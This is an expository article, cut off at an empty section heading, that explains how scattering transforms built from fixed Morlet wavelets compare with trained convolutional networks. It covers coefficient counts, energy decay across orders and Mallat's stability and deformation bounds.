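# Scattering transforms and wavelet models as explanations of deep network features

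## Why compare a trained image network with a fixed mathematical transform?

A convolutional neural network processes images by passing them through many layers of filters. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers in those filters over many labelled examples until the network makes few errors. A scattering transform has the same layered structure, but its filters need no training. They are wavelets, short oscillating patterns with an explicit formula, so every number the transform computes has a known formula too. Since about 2012 researchers have compared the two, first for image classification and later for texture, denoising and video. They want to find out which properties of trained networks follow from mathematics people already understand, and which come only from training.

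### What a convolutional layer does

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Each layer takes in a set of channels and outputs a new set.

A spatial filter is a small grid of weights, often 3×3, that slides over one channel. At each position, the layer multiplies the nine values under a 3×3 filter by the nine weights and adds the products. For example, a filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The sum is 0 over a patch of uniform sky, and 3 where dark pixels of value 0 on the left meet bright pixels of value 1 on the right. The output is a new grid with large values along vertical edges and values near zero elsewhere. Because the weights are the same at every position, shifting the image only shifts the output.

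Most layers have many input channels. Each of them then gets its own grid of weights, and the layer sums the filtered results, as *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) sets out. Mallat (2016), in *Understanding deep convolutional networks*, writes the whole operation as

$$x_j(u,k') = \rho\Big(\sum_k \big(x_{j-1}(\cdot,k) \star w_{j,k'}(\cdot,k)\big)(u)\Big),$$

where $u$ is a position, $k$ an input channel, $k'$ an output channel, $\star$ the sliding filter and $\rho$ a simple nonlinear function.

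With 3×3 filters and 64 input channels, one output channel needs 64 × 9 = 576 weights, and a layer with 64 output channels needs 36,864. As *Xception* (2016) describes it, each set of 576 weights maps spatial and cross-channel correlations simultaneously. Designers often separate these two tasks. The depthwise separable convolution that *XSepConv* (2020) describes first applies one spatial filter to each input channel, then mixes the channels at each position separately with a 1×1 convolution. This takes 576 + 4,096 = 4,672 weights, about an eighth of the original number, but all 64 outputs must share the same filtered version of each input.

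A 3×3 layer can also be split into fixed spatial filters and learned channel mixing without limiting what it can compute. With 64 input channels, applying nine fixed filters to each channel produces 576 intermediate channels, which a 1×1 convolution then combines using 576 learned weights per output. The filters can be the nine one-pixel shifts or any other nine linearly independent 3×3 patterns. This reproduces any ordinary 3×3 layer exactly, so fixing the spatial filters in advance does not by itself restrict the layer. It restricts the layer when the fixed filters are too few, or too similar, to build the filters that training would have chosen.

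The network then applies a nonlinearity to the sum, usually the ReLU, or rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero: $\rho(\alpha)=\max(0,\alpha)$. Networks often add a learned constant, called a bias, just before this step. Oyallon (2017) points out in *Analyzing and Introducing Structures in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a hundred layers with no nonlinearity between them would amount to one linear operation.

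Many layers also subsample by keeping every second position or the largest value in each 2×2 block, which is the common setting according to *An Introduction to Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). The grids shrink, and each remaining value depends on a wider patch of the image. According to Mallat, this patch has width $2^j\ell$ after $j$ layers if the filters have width $\ell$ and every layer halves the grid's width. The number of channels meanwhile grows, so variability across space turns into variability along channels, as *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks* (Guth, Zarka and Mallat, 2021) describes it.

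A feature is the value of one channel at one position. Researchers also use the word for the whole channel or for the pattern it responds to.

### Why the weights do not explain themselves

AlexNet, the network that set off the revival of neural networks in 2012, has about 60 million weights, learned from about a million images. Anyone can inspect these weights, but Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) note in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* that it is often hard to understand how a trained network's weights together produce a decision, even though mathematics fully specifies the computation.

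Trained image networks are hard to interpret partly because the training objective penalises wrong final answers but, as Oyallon observes, gives no indication of what the inner layers should do. Deeper filters are also harder to interpret than shallow ones. A first-layer filter acts on pixels, so one can display it as a small picture and see an edge or a patch of stripes. A filter five layers up acts on dozens or hundreds of channels, each already a complicated nonlinear function of the image. Bruna and Mallat, in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012), blamed these cascaded nonlinearities for the poor understanding of the whole architecture, and *A Learnable ScatterNet* (2019) still called the situation beyond the first layer "deeply unsatisfying".

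It is also unclear which object to interpret. Swapping two channels in one layer and the matching weights in the next reorders the network's parameters without changing what it computes. One popular method collects the images that most excite a single channel, but Oyallon cites evidence that arbitrary combinations of channels are interesting directions too, so there is no special reason to treat the single channel as the unit of explanation.

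### Waves, wavelets and phase

The alternative is to start from filters that people do understand. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each a pattern of soft parallel stripes that covers the entire image with one spacing and one direction. The transform gives a complex number for each wave. Its modulus is the strength of the stripes, and its phase fixes where the bright stripes fall. Sliding the whole image sideways changes the phases but not the moduli (ignoring effects at the border), so the moduli are the same whether a cat is on the left or the right.

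The Fourier modulus can change substantially when the image stretches a little, which makes it less suitable for a classifier than it first appears. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) shows that a change of size by a fraction $s$ moves a wave of frequency $\xi$ to $(1-s)\xi$. This displacement, $s|\xi|$, grows without limit as the stripes get finer. If $s$ is 1%, a pattern with 4 stripes across the image now has 3.96, which is hardly a difference, but a pattern with 100 stripes now has 99, which is a different wave with its own place in the list. Two photographs of the same woollen jumper, one slightly stretched, can therefore have quite different Fourier moduli at the scale of the wool.

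A wavelet covers only a small patch of the image and has a few stripes that fade out on all sides. Its positive and negative parts cancel, so it gives zero on a uniform area. The Morlet wavelet, a common choice for images, is essentially a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped bump. Enlarging and rotating one wavelet produces a family. Mallat illustrates this with four scales, each twice the last, and four orientations, which give sixteen filtered images plus one blurred copy that keeps the coarser structure. Small wavelets respond to threads and sharp edges, while large ones respond to broad outlines. Over smooth regions, nearly all of them give values close to zero. Each wavelet also responds to a band of stripe spacings, and the band widens in proportion to the frequency. Ninety-nine stripes and a hundred fall into the same band, so the small stretch barely changes the response.

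These wavelets are complex, so each is in practice a pair of filters whose stripes differ by a quarter of a period. The two outputs at a point again make an arrow. When an edge moves slightly, the arrow turns but its length barely changes. The arrow's angle, or phase, therefore encodes the edge's fine position, while its length, or modulus, measures how strongly stripes of that size and direction are present nearby. Averaging the moduli removes the position and keeps this measure of strength. Averaging the raw outputs would give zero, because they swing between positive and negative. A scattering transform is a cascade that repeats wavelet filtering and modulus, then takes a local average.

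According to Mallat, replacing the modulus with a ReLU before averaging gives nearly the same result, up to a factor of two. This suggests why comparing the transform with trained networks is reasonable.

### From wavelet theory to a research programme

Alfréd Haar described the first wavelet in 1909. The modern theory dates from the early 1980s, when Jean Morlet and Alex Grossmann used the French word *ondelette* ("small wave") for these functions. Stéphane Mallat, Ingrid Daubechies and others developed the theory later that decade. The JPEG 2000 image format relies on wavelets.

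Mallat's *Group Invariant Scattering*, published in a journal in 2012, is a work of pure mathematical analysis. Mallat wanted a description of a signal that ignores translation, changes little under small deformations, and still retains fine detail. He notes the likeness to neural networks in one sentence, saying that the cascade "can also be interpreted as a convolutional neural-network". Bruna and Mallat then developed this idea, presenting scattering as a deep convolutional network that mathematicians can analyse.

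Mallat's 2016 paper turned this comparison into a research programme. It starts from a difficulty that any learning system faces, which is that functions of many variables can take a huge number of examples to learn. By Oyallon's count, learning a function of only 30 variables to moderate accuracy takes about a billion examples if all we know is that the function is smooth, and an image has around a hundred thousand variables. Networks learn from far fewer examples than this implies, so the functions they learn must have some regularity beyond smoothness. Mallat looks for it in symmetries, which are changes to the image that don't change the correct answer. Translations are the simplest case, but a translation of an image has only two parameters. Small deformations are a much larger family and constrain the function much more, but nobody knows in advance how large they can be before the answer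 changes, because a bend that leaves one handwritten digit legible can turn another into a different digit.

Mallat then removes channel mixing from the network. If every output channel comes from a single input channel, the network becomes a branching tree of filters, and he shows that this tree computes a scattering transform, with true wavelets when the filters are enlarged and rotated copies of one another. There are theorems for this restricted network, but the argument becomes more speculative when he puts the mixing back. He proposes that learned mixing extends the treatment of translations to other symmetries: rotations, changes of musical pitch and, in deep layers, even differences between styles of chair. It must also keep images of different classes apart while shrinking the differences within a class. No training algorithm computes these symmetry groups, which he calls "mathematical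 ghosts behind filters", and he concludes that "this is only a framework", without the approximation theorems or convergence guarantees that a full theory would need.

### What a match or a gap allows one to infer

An interpretable baseline is a model with a fully known computation that researchers score on the same measure as a trained network. In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) explain why such a baseline is useful. Working out the precise operations of a network's early layers is complicated and, they suspect, may be intractable, so they ask instead whether a simpler cascade of unlearned operators could replace those layers. An experiment can answer that question, but the result describes the network with the replacement layers rather than the original one.

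If a fixed transform matches a trained network on some measure, learned features are not needed to do well on that measure. If it does worse, training contributes something, and researchers can look for it by adding learned parts to the transform one at a time. Oyallon reports that a standard classifier on scattering features solves handwritten digit recognition, where images differ mainly by small shifts and deformations. The fixed transform still does worse than trained networks on photographs of objects. Zarka, Guth and Mallat, in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020), kept the wavelets fixed, trained the channel mixing between layers, and more than halved the fixed transform's error. Much of what training adds can therefore come from learning the mixing, without changing the spatial filters.

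A performance gap between a scattering transform and a trained network can be attributed to one ingredient only if the two models differ in little else, but a plain scattering transform often has fewer layers as well as fixed filters. Similar performance on an easy test means little if almost any sensible features would do well on it. The classifier at the end of a scattering pipeline also usually learns from labelled examples, so the features need no learning but the whole system usually does. Researchers still use the method, and *Bayesian Scattering* (2026) proposes the same fixed features as a baseline for how well image models estimate their own uncertainty.

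A more basic limit is that two systems can be equally accurate but compute different things. For example, two classifiers might both recognise cows in 95% of test photographs, one from the outline of the animal and the other from the green of the pasture. Testing them on a photograph of a cow on a beach could reveal the difference. Zhang and colleagues make a related distinction between explaining an architecture and explaining a particular set of weights. An explanation of an architecture may fit every network of that design, even though networks with different weights perform different computations. A network that starts out as a readable algorithm can also drift away from it under ordinary training.

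Research on scattering therefore relies on three kinds of evidence: equal performance, equal internal structure, and intervention on a trained network. Equal performance is the easiest to obtain. Guth presents an 11-layer network with fixed spatial filters and learned channel mixing that matches the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. This shows that a network can reach such accuracy without learning its spatial filters, but not what the filters inside ResNet-18 do.

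To show that a trained network and a fixed transform have the same internal structure, researchers compare the network's weights or features with what the mathematics predicts. The best-known observation is that AlexNet's first layer contains filters that look like wavelets, which Oyallon and colleagues cite as a reason for combining the two approaches. Such evidence concerns the trained network itself, but it depends on how one measures resemblance, and a network may contain a structure that barely affects its decisions.

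Researchers can test that dependence by changing one component of a trained network, such as replacing one layer's learned spatial filters with the nearest wavelets, and measuring how the output changes while all the other weights stay fixed. If accuracy stays about the same, the discarded detail did not matter much to this network on this task. A large drop is harder to interpret, because the later layers may simply be receiving inputs unlike those they were trained on.

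Oyallon and colleagues built a hybrid network with a scattering transform in place of the early layers and trained the layers above it. It reached accuracy similar to ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. This is strong evidence of equal performance, but the experiment was not an intervention on a network that had already learned its own early layers, because the upper layers learned to work with the scattering transform from the start.

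## How does a scattering transform turn an image into features?

In Oyallon and colleagues' hybrid network, the scattering transform turns a 224×224-pixel colour photograph into a 28×28 grid with 651 numbers at each position.

### The wavelets

Most scattering transforms for images use the Morlet wavelet. In *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, Bruna and Mallat define it as

$$\psi(u) = C_1\,\big(e^{i\xi\cdot u} - C_2\big)\,e^{-|u|^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

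where $u$ is a position relative to the centre of the filter. The term $e^{i\xi\cdot u}$ is a complex wave, whose real and imaginary parts are the pair of shifted stripe patterns. The vector $\xi$ sets the direction and frequency of the stripes, and the last factor is the bell-shaped bump, with width $\sigma$. The constant $C_2$ makes the values of the filter sum to zero, and $C_1$ sets the overall size. Bruna and Mallat use $\sigma = 0.85$ pixels and a frequency of $3\pi/4$, which puts the stripes about 2.7 pixels apart, so only one or two fit under the bump. Sifre and Mallat (2014), in *Rigid-Motion Scattering for Texture Classification*, allow a bump that is longer in one direction than the other, which changes how selective the filter is about orientation.

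Enlarging and rotating this one wavelet gives the whole family:

$$\psi_{j,\theta}(u) = 2^{-2j}\,\psi\big(2^{-j} r_{-\theta}u\big).$$

Here $r_{-\theta}$ is a rotation by the angle $-\theta$. The scale index $j$ runs from 0 to $J-1$, and $\theta$ takes $L$ equally spaced values over half a turn. The other half turn is redundant because rotating a Morlet wavelet by 180° only flips the sign of its imaginary part, which doesn't change the modulus of its response to an image. With $J=3$ and $L=8$ there are 24 wavelets, whose stripes are about 2.7, 5.3 or 10.7 pixels apart. A Gaussian blur $\phi_J$, with a width of about $2^J$ pixels, captures everything coarser.

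The outputs of Bruna and Mallat's Morlet wavelets and their blur together hold between 75% and 100% of an image's energy, which is the sum of its squared pixel values. Wavelets built from cubic splines preserve all of it.

### The cascade

The zeroth-order coefficient is a local average of the image $x$:

$$S_0x(u) = x\star\phi_J\,(2^J u).$$

The factor $2^J$ means that the transform keeps one value every $2^J$ pixels in each direction. The blurred image changes so slowly that a denser grid would mostly repeat information. These values barely change when the image moves by much less than $2^J$ pixels, but they don't capture edges or texture.

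To describe these details, the transform filters the image with each wavelet, takes the modulus at every position, and only then averages. This gives the first-order coefficients:

$$S_1x(u,j_1,\theta_1) = \big|x\star\psi_{j_1,\theta_1}\big|\star\phi_J\,(2^J u).$$

Each pair $(j_1,\theta_1)$ produces one channel. The average discards where in the window the stripes are and how unevenly they fill it.

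The transform recovers part of this lost information by going back to the modulus maps $|x\star\psi_{j_1,\theta_1}|$ as they were before averaging. It treats each map as a new image, filters it with the same wavelets, takes the modulus again and averages:

$$S_2x(u,j_1,\theta_1,j_2,\theta_2) = \Big|\,\big|x\star\psi_{j_1,\theta_1}\big|\star\psi_{j_2,\theta_2}\Big|\star\phi_J\,(2^J u).$$

The first wavelet measures the strength of a pattern at each position, and the second measures how that strength varies from place to place. Averaging after the second wavelet again loses information, which a third round could partly recover, and so on. Researchers call a sequence such as $(j_1,\theta_1),(j_2,\theta_2)$ a path, and the number of wavelets in it is the order of the coefficient.

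### Counting the coefficients

The transform keeps only second-order paths whose second wavelet has the larger scale, $j_1<j_2$, for a reason explained below. There are $J(J-1)/2$ such pairs of scales and $L^2$ pairs of angles for each, so the number of channels is

$$1 + JL + \tfrac{1}{2}J(J-1)L^2.$$

For $J=3$ and $L=8$, the transform produces 1 + 24 + 192 = 217 channels. It processes the three colour channels of an image separately, which brings the total to 651. The averaging window is $2^3=8$ pixels wide, so a 224×224 image shrinks to a 28×28 grid. The output has 28 × 28 × 651 = 510,384 numbers, about 3.4 times as many as the 150,528 pixel values in the input. *Scattering Transform Based Image Clustering using Projection onto Orthogonal Complement* (2020) uses the same settings on 32×32 greyscale images and reports 3,472 coefficients per image, which is 217 channels on a 4×4 grid.

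A wider window gives more channels but far fewer positions. With $J=4$ the photograph becomes a 14×14 grid with 1,251 channels, or about 1.6 times the input, and from $J=5$ the output is smaller than the input. As Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017), in *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, point out, each position then describes its own neighbourhood of the image, and the neighbourhoods do not overlap. (The blur has soft edges, so this is only approximately true.)

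To see what the averaging discards, Oyallon and colleagues tried to reconstruct 256×256 photographs from their scattering coefficients. They started from noise and used gradient descent to adjust the pixels until the new image's coefficients approached the photograph's. This worked well for $J$ from 2 to 4. At $J=5$ and 6, several corners and borders came out wrong even though the coefficients were almost identical, so quite different images can have nearly the same features. At $J=7$, only some textures were recovered. Gradient descent can also get stuck, so a bad reconstruction alone does not prove that the coefficients lack the information. The near-identical coefficients at $J=5$ and 6 are better evidence that information was lost.

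A straightforward program for the transform stores many intermediate maps. Oyallon and colleagues reduced memory use by computing each path to its end before starting the next, which let them run the transform on GPUs. A batch of 128 colour images of 256×256 pixels took 0.71 seconds with $J=2$, compared with 160 seconds for an earlier program on CPUs.

In November 2018, Andreux, Angles and colleagues released *Kymatio*, an open-source Python library that implements this method. It handles sound and other one-dimensional signals, images, and three-dimensional data such as electron densities. A user chooses $J$ and the input size, then calls the transform like a neural network layer. Kymatio can also compute how each coefficient changes with each input value, so researchers can train networks around the transform or search for signals with given coefficients. *Musical Metamerism with Time–Frequency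 Scattering* (2026) uses this feature to pass gradients back through second-order coefficients to a sound wave.

### Why few paths and two orders are enough

With 24 wavelets there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible second-order paths, but the transform keeps only the 192 that go from fine stripes to coarser ones. The others carry almost no energy because of the modulus. Near any point, a wavelet's response is a fast wave multiplied by a slowly varying strength, and the modulus removes the wave and keeps the strength. *Exponential decay of scattering coefficients* (Waldspurger, 2016) describes this in terms of frequency. The response occupies a band around the wavelet's own frequency, and the modulus moves this band to zero without making it much wider. A second wavelet with the same or a higher frequency therefore has almost no response.

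This depends on the wavelets being complex. A real wavelet's response keeps crossing zero, and its absolute value has a sharp kink at every crossing. These kinks contain high frequencies, so the energy need not move to lower frequencies.

Each further order moves the remaining energy to still lower frequencies, until the blur $\phi_J$ captures it. Bruna and Mallat measured the share of an image's energy in each order, using spline wavelets on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of objects. They first subtracted each image's mean. The table gives the average percentages for three window widths.

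| Window | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels ($J=3$) | 76.29 | 21.92 | 1.54 | 0.02 |
| 32 pixels ($J=5$) | 44.6 | 45.26 | 8.9 | 0.61 |
| 128 pixels ($J=7$) | 0 | 73.37 | 21.98 | 3.56 |

These figures count only the paths from fine to coarse. At $J=3$ they add up to nearly 99.8% of the energy, leaving about 0.2% for the discarded paths and higher orders combined. A third order would add 512 channels to the existing 217 but capture only 0.02% of the energy. Stopping at two orders is harder to justify with wide windows, where the third order holds a few per cent.

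A theorem by Waldspurger explains the decay for one-dimensional signals, and it covers Morlet wavelets. For any order $n\geq 2$, the total energy of the modulus maps at that order, before averaging, is at most

$$\int |\hat f(\omega)|^2\,\Big(1-e^{-2\omega^2/(ra^n)^2}\Big)\,d\omega,$$

where $\hat f$ is the Fourier transform of the signal and $r>0$ and $a>1$ are constants that depend on the wavelets and the window. The bracket is close to zero for frequencies well below $ra^n$. Each extra order thus multiplies by $a$ the range of frequencies that can no longer contribute much. A digital signal has a highest frequency, so sooner or later nothing is left. The theorem does not say that two orders are enough, however, because $a$ may be only slightly larger than 1. That conclusion rests on the measurements.

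For a signal made of a limited number of pure waves, *Une ou deux composantes ?* (2019) gives the sharper result that the energy drops to zero once the order exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of waves.

A feature's energy is also a poor indicator of how useful it is for classification. Oyallon and Mallat (2014), in *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification*, classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection using 8-pixel windows. First-order features gave 72.6% accuracy, and adding second-order features raised this to 80.3%, although at this window width the second order held only 1.54% of the energy in the Caltech photographs. The blurred image holds most of the energy, but it varies with lighting and contains little information about shape.

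### What the first order describes

First-order coefficients resemble SIFT, a hand-designed description of small image patches that was standard in image recognition before 2012. SIFT measures the brightness gradient at each pixel, sorts the gradients into eight directions, and adds up their strengths over a small block. A gradient is roughly the response of a small edge filter, and Bruna and Mallat explain that one can closely approximate SIFT's numbers by filtering the image with the derivative of a Gaussian in eight directions, taking absolute values and blurring the result. This is the formula for $S_1$ with a different wavelet and only the finest scale.

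First-order scattering refines the edge-filter features engineers already used. It adds coarser scales, and its complex wavelets separate stripe spacings and directions more finely than an edge filter can.

### What the second order adds

Two striped images show what the first order misses. In image A the stripes have the same contrast everywhere. In image B the contrast slowly swells and fades from left to right:

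$$x_A(u) = \cos(\omega u_1), \qquad x_B(u) = \big(1+\cos(\varepsilon u_1)\big)\cos(\omega u_1).$$

The stripes might be 5 pixels apart, for example, and the contrast might rise and fall once every 100 pixels. Take a wavelet tuned to the stripes that passes the frequencies near $\omega$ unchanged. It keeps only half of each cosine, the part that turns in one direction, so the modulus of its response is $\tfrac12$ everywhere for image A and $\tfrac12(1+\cos\varepsilon u_1)$ for image B. Over a window wide enough to contain several swellings, both average to $\tfrac12$. The first-order coefficients are the same. (For wavelets tuned to neighbouring frequencies the match is only approximate, but it improves as the swelling gets slower.)

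The next step applies a second wavelet, tuned to the slow frequency $\varepsilon$. For image A, the input is constant, and a wavelet's response to a constant is zero, so the second-order coefficient is 0. For image B, the input is $\tfrac12\cos(\varepsilon u_1)$ and the modulus of the response is $\tfrac14$, so the second-order coefficient is $\tfrac14$.

The Fourier spectrum would also separate these two images. Bruna and Mallat give a harder example, in which a photographed texture and a random Gaussian pattern have the same Fourier power spectrum. They divided the squared distance between the two by the variation among samples of the random pattern. The ratio was 1 for first-order coefficients and 5 for second-order coefficients, so the first order could not tell the textures apart. The power spectrum depends only on products of two pixel values, whereas second-order coefficients depend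 on products of up to four.

Second-order coefficients are largest when a wavelet response is concentrated in a few places. Suppose one response equals 1 at each of 100 positions, and another equals 10 at a single position and 0 at the rest. Both have energy 100, but their averages are 1 and 0.1. The first-order coefficient therefore contains little of the second response's energy, and most of it passes to the higher orders. For the same reason, an image with smooth regions and a few sharp edges has larger second-order coefficients than a uniform texture with the same first-order coefficients.

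The two angles in a second-order coefficient also determine the direction of the variation it measures. If the angles are equal, the coefficient measures variation across the stripes, such as gaps between groups of stripes. If they differ by 90°, it measures variation along the stripes, such as long lines broken into dashes. Oyallon and colleagues note that rotating the image shifts both angles equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

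### Combining orientations

Each path starts from a single orientation and is computed separately from the other paths, which limits what even second-order coefficients can describe. Sifre and Mallat show this with two textures that have the same vertical and horizontal parts, but in one the horizontal parts are shifted diagonally relative to the vertical ones. A simple example would be rows of plus signs and the same strokes pulled apart. The vertical wavelets give the same averages for both textures, and so do the horizontal ones. No coefficient depends on whether the strokes meet, so the ordinary transform cannot distinguish the two.

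Their remedy is to filter across orientations as well as positions. After the first modulus, the transform has a strength for every position $p$ and every angle $\theta$. Rotating the image moves the positions around and shifts the angles, much as sliding the image shifts positions, so wavelets can handle both in the same way. Oyallon and Mallat use a simple version called roto-translation scattering, in which the second filter is a product of two wavelets:

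$$\psi_{j,\beta,k}(p,\theta) = \psi_{j,\beta}(p)\,\bar\psi_k(\theta).$$

The first factor is an ordinary image wavelet with scale $j$ and direction $\beta$, and the second is a one-dimensional wavelet of scale $k$ that runs along the angles. The response depends on how the strengths of different orientations vary together around a point, which also makes it sensitive to corners. The number of second-order channels doubles, which raises the total from 217 to 409 for $J=3$ and $L=8$.

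Sifre and Mallat also made the final features independent of rotation, which suits textures because cloth, for example, is the same material at any angle. Oyallon and Mallat kept information about rotation because objects and scenes usually have a right way up, and let the classifier learn how much of it to ignore.

### How the parts compare with a trained network

The filters of a scattering transform are fixed, and its coarse wavelets cover many more pixels than the 3×3 filters of a trained network. Oyallon and Mallat show that a network can get the same result as a large wavelet with a stack of small filters, by blurring and subsampling the image several times and then applying a small striped filter. A ReLU or modulus after each blur changes nothing, because blurring positive pixel values gives positive values.

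A scattering transform's depth as a network is $J$, the number of times it halves the grid, while its order is the number of times a modulus removes a phase. A second-order transform with $J=6$ corresponds to six layers, but at most two moduli on any path change their input, whereas in a trained network every layer can apply a nonlinearity that does so.

The modulus combines the real and imaginary parts of a response into one number, whereas a ReLU acts on a single number. Bruna and Mallat derive the modulus from a few requirements. Some nonlinearity is necessary because the raw wavelet responses average to zero, and no linear step that treats all positions alike can change that. If the nonlinearity must give the same result whether it comes before or after a deformation, it has to act on each position separately. If it must also preserve energy and never increase the difference between two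 signals, the only option is the modulus, apart from a constant rotation of the phase. A ReLU does not preserve energy because it sets negative values to zero. The designers chose these requirements, and a trained network need not meet them.

At each layer, a scattering transform averages its maps, sends the averages straight to the output, and passes the unaveraged maps to the next layer. The output therefore contains coefficients from every order. Trained networks often use max pooling instead and pass on only the pooled values, and they usually output only their last layer.

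The largest structural difference is that an ordinary convolutional layer combines all its input channels, while each scattering channel comes from a single path that starts in one colour channel. If a patch of 8×8 pixels contains a red edge and a green edge, the transform measures the average strength of each but does not record whether they coincide. A classifier that receives only these averages cannot reliably determine whether they do.

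Roto-translation scattering adds mixing across angles, with fixed weights, but it still does not combine colours or filter along scales. Oyallon and Mallat say that extending the construction to other kinds of variation is not difficult mathematically. Finding out which kinds matter for recognising objects is harder, and they suggest that supervised training identifies them.

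## What has been proved about scattering, and does it hold for trained networks?

In *Group Invariant Scattering*, Mallat proved that a scattering transform never amplifies noise, that shifting the input changes its features less and less as the averaging window widens, and that a small deformation changes them only a little. Bruna and Mallat later suggested that trained networks classify images well because training makes them stable to deformations too. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on 15 networks in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*. The accurate networks responded much less to a deformation than to random noise of the same size. But stability to deformations, measured without the comparison to noise, did not correlate strongly with accuracy.

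### What Mallat proved

Write $Sx$ for all the scattering coefficients of an image $x$, and $\|x\|$ for the size of the image, which is the square root of its energy. For any two images,

$$\|Sx-Sy\|\le\|x-y\|.$$

Noise of size 1 moves the scattering features by at most 1. The wavelet transform is linear and never increases energy, so it never increases the distance between two images. The modulus cannot increase it either, because $\big||a|-|b|\big|\le|a-b|$ for any two complex numbers. The scattering transform only repeats these two steps.

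A transform that outputs zero for every image would also satisfy this inequality. Mallat rules that out by proving that $\|Sx\|=\|x\|$, provided the transform keeps every order and the wavelets meet a technical condition. He checked this condition numerically for a spline wavelet in one dimension. Two different images with the same norm can still have the same features, because the equality constrains only the length of each feature vector.

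When an image shifts by $c$ pixels, the change in its features goes to zero as the window $2^J$ grows. For mildly regular images, the change shrinks roughly in proportion to $|c|/2^J$, so a 2-pixel shift changes the features about one-eighth as much with a 64-pixel window as with an 8-pixel window. Widening the window also never increases the distance between the features of any two images, so the averaging that hides a shift can hide real differences too.

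A deformation moves each point $u$ by its own displacement $\tau(u)$ and turns $x$ into $x_\tau(u)=x(u-\tau(u))$. The gradient $\nabla\tau$ measures how quickly the displacement changes from place to place. It is zero for a plain shift and 0.02 everywhere for a 2% stretch. For images confined to a fixed region, and a transform that keeps $m$ orders (counting the zeroth), the bound is

$$\|Sx_\tau-Sx\|\le C\,m\,\|x\|\left(\frac{\max|\tau|}{2^J}+\max|\nabla\tau|+\max|H\tau|\right).$$

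$H\tau$ collects the second derivatives of the displacement and is small for a smooth deformation. Mallat proves that one constant $C$ works for all such images and deformations, but does not compute it. He requires the displacement's gradient to be at most 1/2, which keeps the image from folding over itself.

Bruna and Mallat, in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, point out that the first term is negligible once $2^J$ reaches $\max|\tau|/\max|\nabla\tau|$. The features then change in proportion to the gradient alone. This takes a wide window. If a 256-pixel image stretches horizontally by 2% about its centre, points at the left and right edges move by 2.56 pixels, so the window has to be 2.56/0.02 = 128 pixels wide. With the 8-pixel window common in practice, the first term is 0.32, sixteen times the gradient. Most of the change the bound allows then comes from displacement, and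 the classifier has to handle it.

A small displacement changes the features predictably, which helps the classifier somewhat. Mallat shows that the change is approximately $-\tau\cdot\nabla Sx$, which is linear in the displacement $\tau$. Subtracting this prediction replaces the first term by its square, about 0.10 in the example. Mallat also suggests using the formula in reverse to estimate how far each point has moved between two video frames.

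The bound also has the right order of magnitude. Enlarging a whole image by a small fraction $s$ changes its features by at least $s\|x\|/2$, because the larger image has more energy.

### Why the Fourier modulus fails

Shifts don't change the Fourier modulus, but no constant $C$ makes it satisfy a bound of this kind. A wave with 100 cycles across the image has a Fourier transform with a narrow peak at 100, about one cycle wide. A 2% stretch moves the peak to 98, where it barely overlaps the old one. The distance between the two Fourier moduli is then close to $\sqrt2\,\|x\|$, as large as if the two images had no frequency in common. For a wave with more cycles, an even smaller stretch causes a change this large.

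A wavelet's band is much wider. The Morlet wavelet that Bruna and Mallat use has a bell-shaped frequency response whose standard deviation is about half its central frequency, or about 50 cycles for a wavelet centred at 100. Moving a wave from 100 to 98 cycles lowers this wavelet's response by less than 0.1%. The response changes more on the slope of the band, where moving a wave from 150 to 147 cycles raises it by about 6%. Doubling these frequencies also doubles the width of the band and the displacement, so the percentages are the same at every scale.

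Centring the image before comparing it doesn't solve the problem. If we always moved the point with the strongest filter response to the middle, the result would not depend on where the object was, but after a 2% stretch only the stripes near the middle would still line up. Halfway to the edge, 25 stripes out, the two patterns would differ by half a stripe, so bright stripes would fall on dark ones. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* proves that the distance between two centred images is at least $1/(2\pi)$ times the distance between their Fourier moduli, so a small stretch that greatly changes the Fourier modulus also greatly changes the centred image.

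Wavelets also need the right nonlinearity. Mallat considers replacing the modulus with an operation that removes the phase by multiplying each wavelet response by an opposite wave, chosen once for the whole image. Averaging the result gives the Fourier modulus at the wavelet's central frequency, which is unstable. Taking the modulus of the wavelet response avoids this instability because it removes the phase separately at each position.

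### Why the deformation bound holds

The proof compares computing the features of the deformed image with deforming the feature maps of the original image. If the two results were identical, only the final blur would matter. The blurred maps vary so slowly that moving their points by $\tau$ changes them by at most about $\max|\tau|/2^J$, relative to their size, which gives the first term of the bound.

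The other terms measure how far the two procedures differ. The modulus contributes nothing, since it acts on each position separately. A wavelet filter also gives the same result either way when the deformation is a plain shift, because its weights are the same everywhere. Under a general deformation, the displacement varies across a wavelet of width $w$ by at most about $w\max|\nabla\tau|$. For a wavelet 10 pixels wide and a 2% stretch, that is 0.2 pixels, so the deformation is almost a plain shift within the wavelet. The spacing of the wavelet's stripes is a fixed fraction of $w$, so the error relative to that spacing is proportional to the gradient, whatever the width. A Fourier wave covers the whole image, so the displacement can vary across it by more than the spacing of its stripes when they are fine.

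Mallat then has to add up the errors from all scales without letting the total grow with the number of scales, which is the main difficulty of the proof. If the image has no fixed size, a logarithmic factor remains in front of the gradient. Each layer adds one such error, and later layers cannot amplify it because they never increase distances. The total over $m$ layers is therefore at most $m$ times the error of one layer, which explains the factor $m$.

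### Theorems that cover learned filters

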